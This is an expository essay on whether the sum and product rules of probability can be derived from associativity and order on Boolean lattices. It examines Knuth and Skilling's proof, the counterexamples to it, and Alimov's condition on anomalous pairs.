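# Deriving the rules of probability from symmetries in how systems combine

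## What is derived, and from what

Probability theory assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each event or statement and gives rules for calculating some of these numbers from others. The sum rule is P(x or y) = P(x) + P(y), where x and y exclude each other. A fair die shows 1 with probability 1/6 and 2 with probability 1/6, so it shows 1 or 2 with probability 1/3. The product rule gives the probability that x and y both hold, P(x and y) = P(x given y) P(y). The chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack is the chance that the first card is an ace, 4/52, times the chance that the second is an ace given that the first was, 3/51. The rest of elementary probability follows from these two rules and the convention that certainty has probability 1. This includes Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

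Mathematicians usually take the sum rule as an axiom. The standard version comes from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 German monograph, translated into English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov, 1950). The book starts from a collection of elementary events and a family of subsets of that collection. Each subset in the family gets a non-negative number, the whole collection gets 1, and the union of two subsets with no element in common gets the sum of their numbers. A further axiom deals with infinite families. Kolmogorov defines the probability of B given A as P(A and B)/P(A). Multiplying by P(A) gives the product rule, so it does not need its own axiom.

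Kolmogorov gave a reason for the sum rule. Suppose an experiment runs n times, A occurs m₁ times, B occurs m₂ times, and the two never occur together. Then "A or B" occurs m₁ + m₂ times, so the fractions of runs in which they occur add, and it "therefore seems appropriate to postulate" that probabilities add. But he offered this only as motivation, and told readers interested only in the mathematics that they could skip it.

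*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2018) describes other ways to set up the theory. In 1917 Sergei Bernstein derived numerical probabilities from qualitative axioms about which propositions are equally likely. In 1922 Evgeny Slutsky proposed a purely mathematical calculus in which each case has a number equal to the sum of the numbers of its subcases. He wanted to call these numbers "valences" and to treat probability as only one interpretation of them. Kolmogorov kept the abstract theory but called it probability.

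Several physicists and mathematicians have since argued that there is no need to postulate the rules. They say that anyone who assigns numbers to statements, and wants the numbers to be consistent with how statements combine, ends up with the sum and product rules or with rules that differ from them only in scale. The physicist Kevin Knuth and the data analyst John Skilling give the fullest version of this argument. The claim also appears well outside the literature on the foundations of probability. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) credits the American physicist Richard Cox with a mathematical proof that, under "certain natural assumptions", probability is "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths". Most of the disagreement is about what those assumptions are and how natural they look when stated in full.

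### One structure for sets and statements

Kolmogorov assigned numbers to sets, while Cox assigned them to statements. For a finite problem, the two approaches differ only in vocabulary. Knuth's *Deriving Laws from Ordering Relations* (2003) uses an example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which someone may have stolen the Queen of Hearts's tarts. Suppose that exactly one of three statements is true: Alice stole them (a), the Knave of Hearts stole them (k), or no one stole them (n). These are the atoms of the problem, the mutually exclusive possibilities from which all other statements are built. Three atoms have 2³ = 8 subsets, and each subset corresponds to the statement that one of its atoms is true.

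| Possibilities still open | Statement |
|---|---|
| {a, k, n} | Alice did it, or the Knave did, or no one did (always true) |
| {a, k} | Someone stole the tarts |
| {a, n} | The Knave did not steal the tarts |
| {k, n} | Alice did not steal the tarts |
| {a} | Alice stole the tarts |
| {k} | The Knave stole the tarts |
| {n} | No one stole the tarts |
| { } | The absurdity, which rules out all three |

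The set {a} is a subset of {a, k}, and "Alice stole the tarts" implies "Someone stole the tarts". For every pair in the table, one set is a subset of the other exactly when its statement implies the other's. Neither {a} nor {k} is a subset of the other, so neither of their statements implies the other. Merging two sets corresponds to joining their statements with "or", and keeping only the elements they share corresponds to joining them with "and". For example, {a, k} and {a, n} share only a, so if someone stole the tarts and it was not the Knave, it was Alice.

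Mathematicians call this structure a Boolean lattice. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest element below both; a Boolean lattice is one that contains every subset of its atoms. If a lattice with three atoms is drawn with each element above the ones it includes and a line for each single step up, it looks like a cube standing on one corner. George Boole noticed in the nineteenth century that logic and sets share an algebra, and Kolmogorov's book has a glossary that pairs "B is a subset of A" with "from the occurrence of event B follows the inevitable occurrence of A". A theorem about numbers assigned to the lattice's elements therefore applies to both Kolmogorov's sets and Cox's statements. In *Foundations of Inference* (2018, first published in 2012), Knuth and Skilling prove their theorem only for finite lattices, which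 can have any finite number of atoms.

### Numbers on the lattice, and three operations

A valuation assigns a real number to each element of the lattice. Knuth and Skilling require it to be faithful to the order, so that if x lies below y, x gets the smaller number. This requirement alone is too weak for calculation. In the tarts problem, a faithful valuation could give the three atoms the value 1 each, the three pairs 10, 11 and 12, and the top 13. Nobody could then calculate the value of a pair from the values of its two atoms. The derivations therefore depend on three operations that build elements out of others, and on the requirement that each operation have a matching rule for the numbers.

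Combination joins two elements that do not overlap. For example, joining "Alice stole the tarts" to "The Knave stole the tarts" gives "Someone stole the tarts". The symbol ⊔ denotes joining elements, and ⊕ denotes the unknown rule that gives the value of the whole from the values of its parts. The valuation with 10, 11 and 12 has no such rule, since 1 ⊕ 1 would have to equal all three numbers. The existence of ⊕ is therefore a substantial assumption, though an easy one to miss.

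The direct product combines two unrelated systems into one. Knuth and Skilling pair the four suits of a pack of cards with three musical keys (flat, natural and sharp), which gives a joint system of twelve atoms, such as "heart and natural". They write × for pairing the elements and ⊗ for the rule that combines their values. The "and" here differs from the one in the tarts table, a distinction Knuth had earlier illustrated with a fruit bowl. "Someone stole the tarts, and it was not the Knave" narrows down one set of possibilities, while "the fruit is an apple, and it is spoiled" combines a set of kinds of fruit with a set of conditions fruit can be in.

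Chaining, the third operation, works on steps between elements, so each of its numbers belongs to a pair of elements. The number p(x | z) is the degree to which z, taken as known, supports x. If x implies y and y implies z, the steps from x to y and from y to z combine into a single step from x to z, and the rule ⊙ gives the value of the long step from the values of the two short ones. *The symmetrical foundation of Measure, Probability and Quantum theories* (Skilling and Knuth, 2018) works through an example whose numbers fit the tarts. If Alice has weight 2, the Knave 4 and no one 3, then "someone" weighs 6 and the whole weighs 9. Alice has 2/6 of "someone", and "someone" has 6/9 of the whole. Multiplying these gives 2/9, Alice's share of the whole. The derivation is supposed to show that multiplication is the only rule that works.

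### Two meanings of "symmetry"

In mathematics and physics a symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. The change that matters most in these derivations is regrouping. It makes no difference whether one first joins Alice to the Knave and then adds "no one", or first joins the Knave to "no one" and then adds Alice:

(x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z)

This property is associativity, and pairing and chaining have it too. Pairing suits, keys and days of the week gives the same triples whichever two lists are paired first. In chaining, the three links from "the ace of hearts" to "a heart", to "a red card", to "a card" make the same chain whichever two are connected first.

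Knuth and Skilling list six symmetries, including these three regroupings. A fourth is that pairing distributes over joining: "club or heart", paired with "natural", is the same as "club with natural" joined to "heart with natural". The remaining two concern order. The valuation must be faithful, and if x ranks below y, then x joined to z must rank below y joined to z. These two are symmetries only in a loose sense, since they constrain the ranking given by the numbers and involve no rearrangement that leaves anything unchanged.

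An older and better-known appeal to symmetry in probability appears in Pierre-Simon Laplace's classical theory, which counts outcomes as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. A die has six faces that differ only in their markings, so each face gets 1/6. This kind of symmetry exchanges one outcome for another and fixes the probabilities of the individual outcomes, or atoms. Symmetry under regrouping fixes how probabilities combine but does not determine their values on the atoms. In the tarts problem, the shares 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 satisfy the sum and product rules, and so do 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Knuth cites a theorem of the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota by which the atoms of such a lattice can take any values. Other principles have to set those values, and Knuth's first example is, confusingly, "symmetry". Skilling and Knuth also use the word both ways. They derive the rules from regrouping,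 and later require starting probabilities to be the same on the left and right when the problem itself is the same on both sides.

### The form of the argument

The argument moves from things to numbers. Joining the three tarts atoms in either grouping produces one and the same statement. That statement has one value, so a calculation that follows the first grouping must agree with a calculation that follows the second:

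(x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z)

Nobody has yet said what ⊕ is. The equation treats it as an unknown, and the question becomes which rules solve it.

Many plausible candidates fail immediately. For example, the rule "add the two values and increase the sum by a tenth" makes wholes larger than their parts and gives the same result in either order, but the result depends on how the values are grouped. With the values 2, 4 and 3, combining the first two first gives 6.6 and then 10.56, while combining the last two first gives 7.7 and then 10.67, so one statement gets two values. Ordinary addition passes, giving 9 both ways. The rule "square the values, add, and take the square root" also passes, giving √29 both ways, but it is only addition on another scale, because the squares add. A change of scale that preserves order is called a regrading, and the derivations treat rules that differ only by a regrading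 as the same rule. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, compared the choice of scale to measuring the pitch of a staircase, which can be stated as an angle or as the ratio of rise to width while the stairs stay the same.

Skilling and Knuth's strategy, which they call eliminative induction, is to discard every rule that fails in some simple case and keep what is left. Knuth and Skilling's central theorem is that, given associativity and the condition on order, joining must be addition, up to a regrading. Pairing and chaining must then be consistent with a scale on which joining adds, so they must be multiplication. Kolmogorov's sum rule and the quotient he used to define conditional probability would then both be theorems.

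The idea has developed over some seventy years. Cox (1946), in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, derived the rules for statements from the logic of "and" and "not", together with assumptions about smoothness. His 1961 book expanded on the article. From 2003, Knuth extended the method from logic to lattices in general, building on proofs by the physicist Ariel Caticha and deriving the sum rule from "or" without using "not". Knuth (2009), in *Measuring on Lattices*, separated two product rules that earlier accounts had treated as one, one for pairing systems and one for changes of context. Knuth and Skilling (2012) combined these results into one finite derivation that assumes neither negation nor continuity. Knuth (2017), in *Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification*, set out which rules hold for which kinds of lattice. In 2018, Skilling and Knuth applied the same symmetries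 to pairs of numbers and derived the rules of quantum theory. The 2018 paper assumes that x ⊕ y equals y ⊕ x for the objects, which the 2012 paper had derived. Skilling and Knuth regard the choice of which properties to assume and which to derive as partly a matter of taste.

The value of these derivations depends on three questions. The first is whether the stated conditions really rule out every rule except addition and multiplication. The second is what the proofs assume besides regrouping. They assume that each element has a single real number as its value, that the value of a whole depends only on the values of its parts, and that joining elements strictly preserves their order. A critic could reject any of these assumptions. The third is what a successful proof would show about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* distinguishes a formal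 theory from an interpretation, which gives the theory's symbols a meaning. The symmetry argument produces a formal theory, which leaves open whether that theory explains what a 30% chance of rain is or why anyone's beliefs should follow the rules.

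## Why joining separate parts becomes addition

Knuth (2015), in *The Deeper Roles of Mathematics in Physical Laws*, recalls asking other physicists, as a student, why two pencils and one more always make three, and why the same is true of pennies, monkeys and stars. A common answer was that this is just measure theory, in which the size of a union of separate sets is the sum of their sizes. But measure theory takes that rule as an axiom, so it doesn't explain why sizes add. The proof in the 2012 paper is an attempt at a better answer.

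The premises are that values are real numbers, that ⊕ is associative, and that joining preserves strict order on both sides: if x < y, then x ⊕ z < y ⊕ z and z ⊕ x < z ⊕ y. Knuth and Skilling state the order condition for each side because they do not assume that x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x.

The premises do not hold for everything people combine. In Knuth's example, someone puts a burning match to a paper napkin and then adds a glass of water. Wetting the napkin first gives a very different result, so no sum rule covers matches, napkins and water at that level of description. Knuth thinks the regularities in how physical things combine have to be found by observation. Logic alone ensures that regrouping sets or statements does not change the result.

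### Numbering the copies of one atom

The proof works like making a ruler. It lays down equal copies of one thing, numbers them, and finds where everything else falls among the marks.

Take a stock of separate atoms that all have the same value, a. They may differ in other ways, as two one-gram weights may differ in colour. Suppose that one of them is worth more than nothing. Joining another atom to both sides of that comparison shows that two are worth more than one. Doing it again shows that three are worth more than two, and so on:

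nothing < 1 of a < 2 of a < 3 of a < …

The original values for one, two, three and more copies of a could be almost any increasing series, such as the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64. The sine function, which gives 0.84, 0.91, 0.14, is ruled out because joining the third copy would lower the total. Any increasing series can be replaced by 1, 2, 3, 4 without changing the order of the values; for the cubes, this means taking cube roots. Associativity then gives addition for copies of a. Joining a pair to a triple gives the same result as joining five atoms one at a time, so 2 ⊕ 3 = 5. On the original scale, this is 8 ⊕ 27 = 125.

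This argument needs many copies, which small problems often lack. The tarts problem has only one Alice, and a fair die has only six equal faces. Knuth and Skilling allow "arbitrarily many atoms of arbitrarily many types", so their rule has to work for systems of every size, and the rule that large problems need also applies to small ones. In their 2018 restatement, Skilling and Knuth make this supply of copies a separate premise, which they call "limitless". One A, two A's and three A's are all different, and only resources and patience limit how far the series goes.

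### Locating a second kind of atom

Let d be an atom of a new type, and suppose one d is worth less than two a's. Joining a d after each side gives d ⊕ d < 2a ⊕ d. Joining two a's before each side of the original comparison gives 2a ⊕ d < 2a ⊕ 2a. So two d's are worth less than four a's. Repeating these steps shows that n d's are worth less than 2n a's, for any n. The same reasoning works for "more than" and "equal to", and Knuth and Skilling call the general result the repetition lemma.

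In Knuth and Skilling's first illustration, a is worth 1 and three d's are worth exactly five a's. A single d must be worth more than 1, because three d's would otherwise be worth at most 3, and less than 2, because three would otherwise be worth at least 6. The premises don't determine where in that gap d falls, since no multiple of a falls there and regrading can move any point in the gap to any other. Knuth and Skilling choose 5/3. Two d's fall between 3 and 4 and get 10/3, and four d's fall between 6 and 7 and get 20/3. With these choices, the multiples of d are evenly spaced on the same scale as the multiples of a, and joining parts adds their values.

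Often no number of d's exactly matches any collection of the earlier atoms, and comparison gives only bounds. If u d's are worth more than r a's, then d must get a value above r/u. If v d's are worth less than s a's, d must get a value below s/v. The repetition lemma guarantees that such bounds never conflict. Repeating the first comparison v times and the second u times gives

rv of a < uv of d < us of a

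so rv is less than us, and r/u is less than s/v. Every lower bound lies beneath every upper bound.

The second illustration starts with three types already on the scale, a = 1, b = √2 and c = √3, and brings in a fourth, d.

| Copies of d | Worth more than | Worth less than | So one d lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a = 2.0000 | a + b = 2.4142 | 2.0000 and 2.4142 |
| 2 | a + 2c = 4.4641 | 2b + c = 4.5605 | 2.2321 and 2.2802 |
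| 3 | a + 4b = 6.6569 | 5a + c = 6.7321 | 2.2190 and 2.2440 |
| 10 | 14a + b + 4c = 22.3424 | 9a + 7b + 2c = 22.3636 | 2.2342 and 2.2364 |

Adding a copy sometimes gives a looser bound (three copies give a worse lower bound than two), but the best bounds so far remain valid. Nine copies raise the lower bound to 2.2360. The paper gives 2.2372 as the upper bound at ten copies, but its own figures allow a tighter one. By 1,000 copies, d lies between 2.236067977497 and 2.236067977505, which fixes it to ten decimal places. The lower figure comes from a comparison with 915 copies and the upper from one with 602. Judgements of more and less are enough to recover √5, the value Knuth and Skilling had built the example around.

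Closing the gap completely requires an assumption that the two axioms do not state. The assumption is that d is not so small that its copies never have a measurable effect, and not so large that a single copy outweighs everything else. Comparisons can then determine d to any desired accuracy. The same steps add another type of atom and, by induction, any number of types. A collection of r a's, t c's and v e's has the value ra + tc + ve whatever the order of joining, so commutativity is a result of the proof. An atom that changes nothing has the value 0, and atoms that lower the total have negative values.

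In the 2018 version, Skilling and Knuth leave the order premise off their list, assume commutativity instead, and reach a weaker general result. A basket of apples and bananas gets one number for each fruit, and joining two baskets adds the numbers for each fruit separately. A single number is enough only when the objects share "only one relevant property". A new kind of object needs its own number unless some quantity of it is equivalent to some quantity of what is already there. Read strictly, this rule would give an atom worth √5 a separate dimension from an atom worth 1. Skilling and Knuth leave such cases to practical judgement, and would treat π and 3.14159265358979 as the same.

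Much of this construction was familiar in the theory of measurement. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, trace the modern version to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901. It deals with quantities such as length and mass, which can be combined by laying rods end to end or putting two objects on the same pan of a balance. The evenly spaced copies are called a "standard sequence", like the centimetre marks on a metre rule. The axioms include associativity, preservation of order and an Archimedean condition, under which enough copies of any object will match or exceed any other. Luce and Suppes say this condition cannot be tested directly. Knuth and Skilling's assumption about d has a similar role, but it appears partway through an appendix rather than among their axioms.

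Luce and Suppes also note that probability is close to this kind of measurement "but not quite", because probabilities add only for events that exclude each other. One can put a second one-gram weight on the pan, but joining "the die shows 1" to itself gives the same event. The theory can be adapted to an operation that works only for some pairs, but the copies in the proof still have to be different events with equal values.

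In his 2015 essay, Knuth claims slightly too much when he says that the argument yields the *countable* additivity axiom of measure theory. The proof joins only finitely many parts, so Kolmogorov's further axiom, about infinite families, does not follow from it.

### Parts that overlap

The sum rule so far covers only parts with nothing in common. The rule for overlapping parts follows by cutting them up. Let x consist of u and v, and let y consist of v and w, where u, v and w are separate. The whole of x and y together is worth u + v + w, while adding the values of x and y gives u + 2v + w. The shared part v has gone in twice, so

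m(x or y) = m(x) + m(y) − m(x and y)

where m stands for the value of an element. In the tarts problem, with Alice at 2, the Knave at 4 and no one at 3, "Alice or the Knave" is worth 6 and "Alice or no one" is worth 5. They share Alice. The two together cover every possibility, and 6 + 5 − 2 gives 9, as it should.

Knuth finds formulas of this shape in many places and traces them all to the same properties of order and regrouping. Two of the examples show that the shape alone is weak evidence of that origin. For positive whole numbers p and q, the logarithm of their least common multiple equals log p + log q minus the logarithm of their greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, this means that 12 = 4 × 6 / 2. This example fits the argument well, because numbers with no common factor behave like separate parts, and the logarithm is the change of scale that turns their product into a sum. Another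 example, one of Knuth's favourites, is the rule that the larger of two numbers equals their sum minus the smaller. This rule would still hold if each number were replaced by its square, its cube or any other function of it, so it does not depend on associativity. It holds simply because one of the two numbers is the larger and the other is the smaller.

### The freedom that remains

The theorem says that for every rule meeting the premises there is an order-preserving function Θ for which

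x ⊕ y = Θ⁻¹(Θ(x) + Θ(y))

The rule converts both values to a new scale, adds them there, and converts the sum back. The function Θ that changes the scale is called the regrading. Such a rule need not look like addition.

Speeds in special relativity are an example. For motion along one line, with speeds written as fractions of the speed of light, u and v combine as (u + v)/(1 + uv). Combining 0.5 with 0.5 gives 1/1.25, or 0.8, and no combination of speeds below 1 reaches 1. The rule is associative and strictly preserves order, so there must be a scale on which it becomes addition. The inverse hyperbolic tangent converts speeds to such a scale, which physicists call rapidity. It turns 0.5 into 0.5493 and 0.8 into 1.0986, which is twice as much.

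Lengths joined at right angles are another example. A rod of length 3 and a rod of length 4 joined this way span a distance of 5, and squaring the lengths makes them additive, since 9 + 16 = 25. In *Basic Concepts of Measurement* (1966), the philosopher of science Brian Ellis used this way of joining rods to argue that only convenience and simplicity favour laying them end to end. On a scale where right-angled joining is addition, the two rods would measure 9 and 16 of a new unit, the "dinch".

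*Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* (1993), a doctoral dissertation, argues against Ellis that the way things are combined identifies the quantity, so right-angled joining would measure something other than length. It adds that even if dinches did measure length, physics would then need new invariance principles, which makes the choice partly empirical. *Alternative combining operations in extensive measurement* (1998) defends the first point against Ellis and against David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky, who had agreed with him.

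The dispute conflates two choices that matter differently for probability. Relabelling the results of a given way of joining rods changes only the formula, while joining the rods differently changes the results themselves. The rods of length 3 and 4 reach 7 end to end and 5 at right angles, and no single scale makes both operations add. For statements, logic has already fixed the operation as "or", so only relabelling remains. For example, someone could report the square of every probability. Each face of a fair die would then get 1/36, and two faces together would get 1/9, by the rule "take square roots, add, and square". Events would keep the same ranking, and taking square roots would recover the ordinary probabilities.

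Knuth and Skilling write of addition that "the symmetries of combination require it", and that any other formulation would break associativity or order. As a statement about formulas this is false, because the rule for combining relativistic speeds breaks neither. A few lines earlier they call additivity "a convenient convention", and Skilling and Knuth say that the premises force the representation only "up to isomorphism", meaning up to a one-to-one relabelling. But every rule that meets the premises is addition on some scale, which is still a strong result because it rules out most of the formulas one might write down. We choose to use the plus sign because it is easy to calculate with. After that, we can change only the unit, by multiplying every value by the same positive number. Probability sets the unit by giving certainty the value 1.

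### Doing without continuity

János Aczél, a Hungarian mathematician, had already proved a theorem with almost the same conclusion, in work published in 1948 and in a 1966 book. Suppose that ⊕ combines any two numbers in an interval into a third number in that interval, and that it is associative, strictly increasing in each number, and continuous, so that a small enough change in either number makes only a small change in the result. Then ⊕ is addition after a continuous change of scale. In 2003 Knuth took this solution directly from Aczél and derived the sum rule from it.

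Knuth and Skilling object to this shortcut because continuity is a property of infinite systems. A finite problem has finitely many values, with nothing between them for ⊕ to be continuous over. No observation could establish continuity, since that would take infinitely fine discrimination. They concede that assuming it would have done no harm, but they also show that the sum rule does not require it. Take a value written in binary, such as 101.011, which is 5⅜, and read the same digits in base 3, where they mean 10 4/27. The new scale preserves order but has jumps in every interval. Just below one half, the converted values approach 1/6, while one half itself becomes 1/3. Joining still works on this scale, though 1 ⊕ 1 is now 3, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, and 10 in base 3 is 3.

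Aczél's proof requires ⊕ to act on a whole interval of numbers. Knuth and Skilling's proof improves on it, but requires an unlimited stock of copies and the assumption that no atom is negligible or overwhelming compared with another. A problem with three atoms has neither the interval nor the copies.

### Dropping one premise at a time

Knuth and Skilling check that each of their premises is necessary by finding a rule that violates only that premise and that no change of scale can turn into addition.

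- The rule ⌊a⌋ + b rounds the first value down to a whole number before adding. It is associative, and it preserves order in the second place but not in the first: 1.2 and 1.7 differ, yet joining 0.5 after either gives 1.5. It also depends on the order of joining, since 1.5 with 1 gives 2 while 1 with 1.5 gives 2.5. No regrading of addition could do that.
- The mirror image, a + ⌊b⌋, preserves order in the first place but not in the second.
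- The rule x² + y² preserves order for positive values, and is continuous and commutative as well, but it is not associative. Joining 1, 1 and 2 gives 8 if the two 1s go first and 26 if they do not. Taking the square root at the end would repair it, and would turn it into the right-angle rule.

Operations that are not associative can still be represented by numbers. Narens and Luce (1976) observed that most work on measurement had dealt with associative operations, which numbers can represent by addition. They set out to study non-associative operations while still requiring an essentially unique numerical scale. Associativity therefore singles out addition among the possible numerical representations.

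The hardest rule to exclude is "take the larger". It is associative, commutative and continuous, and it never ranks a whole below its parts. It fails only because it doesn't preserve strict order. Joining 3 to 1 gives 3, and so does joining 3 to 2, even though 1 is less than 2. In the tarts problem, "Alice or the Knave" would be worth 4, the same as the Knave alone. Knuth and Skilling call such solutions degenerate and require strict order to exclude them. In his 2015 essay, Knuth rejects the rule because it ignores the smaller part, but he states the order condition with "less than or equal to", which the rule satisfies. The exclusion therefore depends on the strict inequality in the 2012 paper. Being able to regroup parts gives no reason to prefer a strict inequality, and some rival calculi of uncertainty are based on maxima.

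## Where order and associativity do not force addition

Strict order rules out "take the larger", but some associative rules that strictly preserve order on both sides still cannot be turned into addition by any change of scale. Knuth and Skilling's theorem is therefore false as stated. A correct version needs a further premise about very small differences and the unlimited supply of copies that their proof uses but their axioms omit.

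### Tenths that never reach one

In a thread about Knuth and Skilling's paper on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, a commenter proposed a rule that treats the whole part of a value differently from the fractional part. Write x = m + f and y = n + g, where m and n are whole numbers and f and g are fractions, at least 0 and less than 1. Then

x ⊕ y = m + n + (2/π) arctan(tan(πf/2) + tan(πg/2))

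The whole parts add. To combine two fractions f and g, the rule adds tan(πf/2) and tan(πg/2), then converts the sum back to a fraction. As f rises from 0 towards 1, tan(πf/2) rises from 0 without limit, so every sum of tangents corresponds to a fraction below 1, and nothing carries over into the whole part. For example, tan(π·0.5/2) = 1, so 0.5 ⊕ 0.5 is the fraction whose tangent is 2, which is about 0.705.

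Both of the theorem's premises hold. Each value can be written as a pair of numbers, a whole part and a tangent, and joining two values adds their whole parts and their tangents separately. This rule is associative because ordinary addition is. Values are ranked by whole part, then by tangent if the whole parts are equal, just as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. Joining the same value to two others adds the same amounts to both pairs, so their ranking doesn't change.

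The table shows what happens to repeated copies of three atoms.

| Copies | Atom worth 0.1 | Atom worth 1 | Atom worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 2 | 2.705 |
| 10 | 0.641 | 10 | 10.937 |
| 100 | 0.960 | 100 | 100.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 1,000 | 1,000.999 |

An atom with value 1 ranks above any collection of atoms with value 0.1, however large. No order-preserving change of scale, or regrading, can make these values additive. On an additive scale the small atom would have some positive value, so enough copies would exceed any fixed number, including the large atom's value. Another commenter objected that the example proves nothing because a regrading could move the collection's value above 1, but that regrading would also have to keep the large atom's value above the collection's.

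Knuth and Skilling's proof excludes this rule only by assuming that no atom is negligible or overwhelming compared with another. They don't list this assumption, which appears in the appendix under the heading "Accuracy". The rule violates it because an atom worth 1 overwhelms atoms worth 0.1.

### Atoms that copying cannot separate

A small change to the rule, which nobody in the thread suggested, gets around that assumption as well. The formula stays the same, but only atoms worth 1 or more are allowed. Every atom then has a whole part of at least 1, so enough copies of any atom will outrank any other atom.

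Addition still fails. In the last two columns of the table, two copies of the larger atom come to 2.705, which is between 2 and 3, and ten copies come to 10.937, which is between 10 and 11. In general, n copies of the atom worth 1.5 lie strictly between n and n + 1 copies of the atom worth 1. Suppose some additive scale gave the smaller atom the value p and the larger one q. Then np < nq < (n + 1)p for every n, so q would have to be greater than p but less than p(1 + 1/n) for every n, which is impossible for real numbers.

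The proof fails at equation 93. Let a be the atom worth 1 and let d be the atom worth 1.5, which has to be placed on a's scale. For every u, u copies of d rank above u copies of a, so d's number must be greater than u/u, which is 1. They rank below u + 1 copies of a, so it must also be less than (u + 1)/u, which is 2 for one copy, 1.1 for ten and 1.001 for a thousand. The repetition lemma guarantees that every lower bound is below every upper bound, and Knuth and Skilling infer from this that some real number δ lies strictly between the two sets of bounds. No real number does here, because any number above 1 exceeds (u + 1)/u once u is large enough, and 1 itself would put d level with a, although d ranks higher.

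In their own example, with the atom worth √5, the bounds close in on a single point. √5 is not one of the bounds, so the atom can take that value. In the new example the bounds close in on 1, which is already assigned. The passage on accuracy shows only that the gap shrinks to nothing, and then assigns d the limiting value. This works for √5, but for the atom worth 1.5 it erases a difference that the ranking contains.

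### When it matters which comes first

The rules so far give the same result in either order. Klazar (2016), in *Alimov's theorem*, describes an associative and strictly ordered system that does not. Its elements are the words that one can spell with the letters a and b, and joining two words means writing one after the other. Shorter words rank below longer ones, and words of equal length go in alphabetical order:

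a < b < aa < ab < ba < bb < aaa < …

Klazar works with the words themselves, but numbering them 1, 2, 3, ... from the left turns the example into a rule for whole numbers of the kind that Knuth and Skilling's theorem is about. The rule for x ⊕ y doubles x once for each letter in y's word and then adds y. So 1 ⊕ 2 = 2 + 2 = 4, the number for "ab", while 2 ⊕ 1 = 4 + 1 = 5, the number for "ba". Grouping makes no difference. For "aba", (1 ⊕ 2) ⊕ 1 = 4 ⊕ 1 = 9 and 1 ⊕ (2 ⊕ 1) = 1 ⊕ 5 = 9. Putting the same letters before or after two words never changes which ranks higher.

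Knuth and Skilling hold that their premises force commutativity, and add that non-commutative systems, such as matrices under multiplication, "cannot be both associative and ordered". The words are a counterexample to the general claim. Addition is commutative and joining words is not, so no regrading can turn joining into addition. The argument again fails at equation 93, because n copies of b always rank below n + 1 copies of a (a < b < aa < bb < aaa < bbb < ...).

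The thread on Knuth and Skilling contains an even smaller example, with just two atoms, worth 1 and 1.01, that combine to make 2.02 in one order and 2.03 in the other. There is nothing else to join, so the example violates none of the premises. Neither example undermines the sum rule for statements, because "Alice or the Knave" and "the Knave or Alice" are the same statement in logic. But both count against the wider claim that order and associativity explain why so many different things add up.

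### Alimov's condition

The missing condition was in print long before the 2012 paper. In 1950 the mathematician N. G. Alimov studied ordered semigroups, which are collections with an associative way of joining elements and a complete ranking that joining strictly preserves. Two elements a and b form an anomalous pair if

na < nb < (n + 1)a for every n

where na stands for n copies of a joined together. For negative elements, which lower whatever they join, the inequalities run the other way. The atoms worth 1 and 1.5 are an anomalous pair under the arctangent rule, and so are the words a and b. Alimov's theorem is that an ordered semigroup with no anomalous pairs is commutative.

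Klazar gives a short proof, which slightly simplifies Alimov's. Take two positive elements, meaning that joining either of them to anything raises the value, and suppose that a ⊕ b ranks below b ⊕ a. Write out several copies of "ab" in a row, and look at them with the first and last letters set apart: ababab is a, then baba, then b. In general, n + 1 copies of ab contain n copies of ba between an a and a b. Therefore

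(n + 1)(a ⊕ b) = a ⊕ n(b ⊕ a) ⊕ b > n(b ⊕ a) > n(a ⊕ b)

The first inequality holds because removing the outer a and b lowers the value. The second holds because replacing each ba with ab lowers it again. So n copies of ba always lie strictly between n copies and n + 1 copies of ab, which makes ab and ba an anomalous pair. If there are no such pairs, ab cannot rank below ba. ba cannot rank below ab either, by the same argument with a and b exchanged, so the two are equal. Klazar handles two negative elements by reversing the inequalities, and derives the mixed case from the other two.

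Excluding anomalous pairs guarantees more than commutativity. Binder (2016), in *Non-Anomalous Semigroups and Real Numbers*, proves that every ordered semigroup without anomalous pairs fits inside the real numbers, so that joining becomes addition and the ranking becomes the usual order of numbers. Assigning a number to one nonzero element fixes all the others, so only the choice of unit is free. OrderedSemigroups, a project in the proof-checking language Lean, formalises the same result with a different proof. It adds a zero if there is none, extends the system so that subtraction is always possible, and then applies Hölder's theorem, the 1901 result behind the modern theory of measurement.

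Having no anomalous pairs is also necessary. Klazar points out that under ordinary addition, for any two positive numbers a < b, n copies of b exceed n + 1 copies of a once n is greater than a/(b − a). With 1 and 1.01, this first happens at n = 101, when 101 copies of 1.01 total 102.01 and 102 copies of 1 total 102. Together, the results give a correct theorem. If any two values can be combined, an associative and strictly ordered rule for positive values is addition on some scale exactly when there are no anomalous pairs.

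This condition also rules out atoms that overwhelm others, so no separate assumption is needed. Binder shows that if x outranks any number of copies of y, then x and "x joined to y" form an anomalous pair. For example, under the arctangent rule, 1 joined to 0.1 gives 1.1, and n copies of 1.1 joined together always give less than n + 1.

Knuth and Skilling's weaker assumption would have been enough if they had allowed subtraction. Subtracting the atom worth 1 from the atom worth 1.5 would then give a positive element so small that no number of copies reaches 1, and the assumption forbids such elements. But they say they avoid assuming that joining has an inverse, so they needed to rule out negligible differences between atoms as well as negligible atoms.

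### Five atoms and only one of each

All the counterexamples to the proof with repeated copies depend on joining copies without end, so they don't apply to a problem with a fixed, finite set of atoms. The commenter who proposed the arctangent rule conceded that one could regrade it to addition when there are only a few atoms, and said that the theorem might be "accidentally true for a finite lattice". Another participant in the thread on Knuth and Skilling became increasingly confident that the proof established the finite version, which Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg had shown to be false in 1959.

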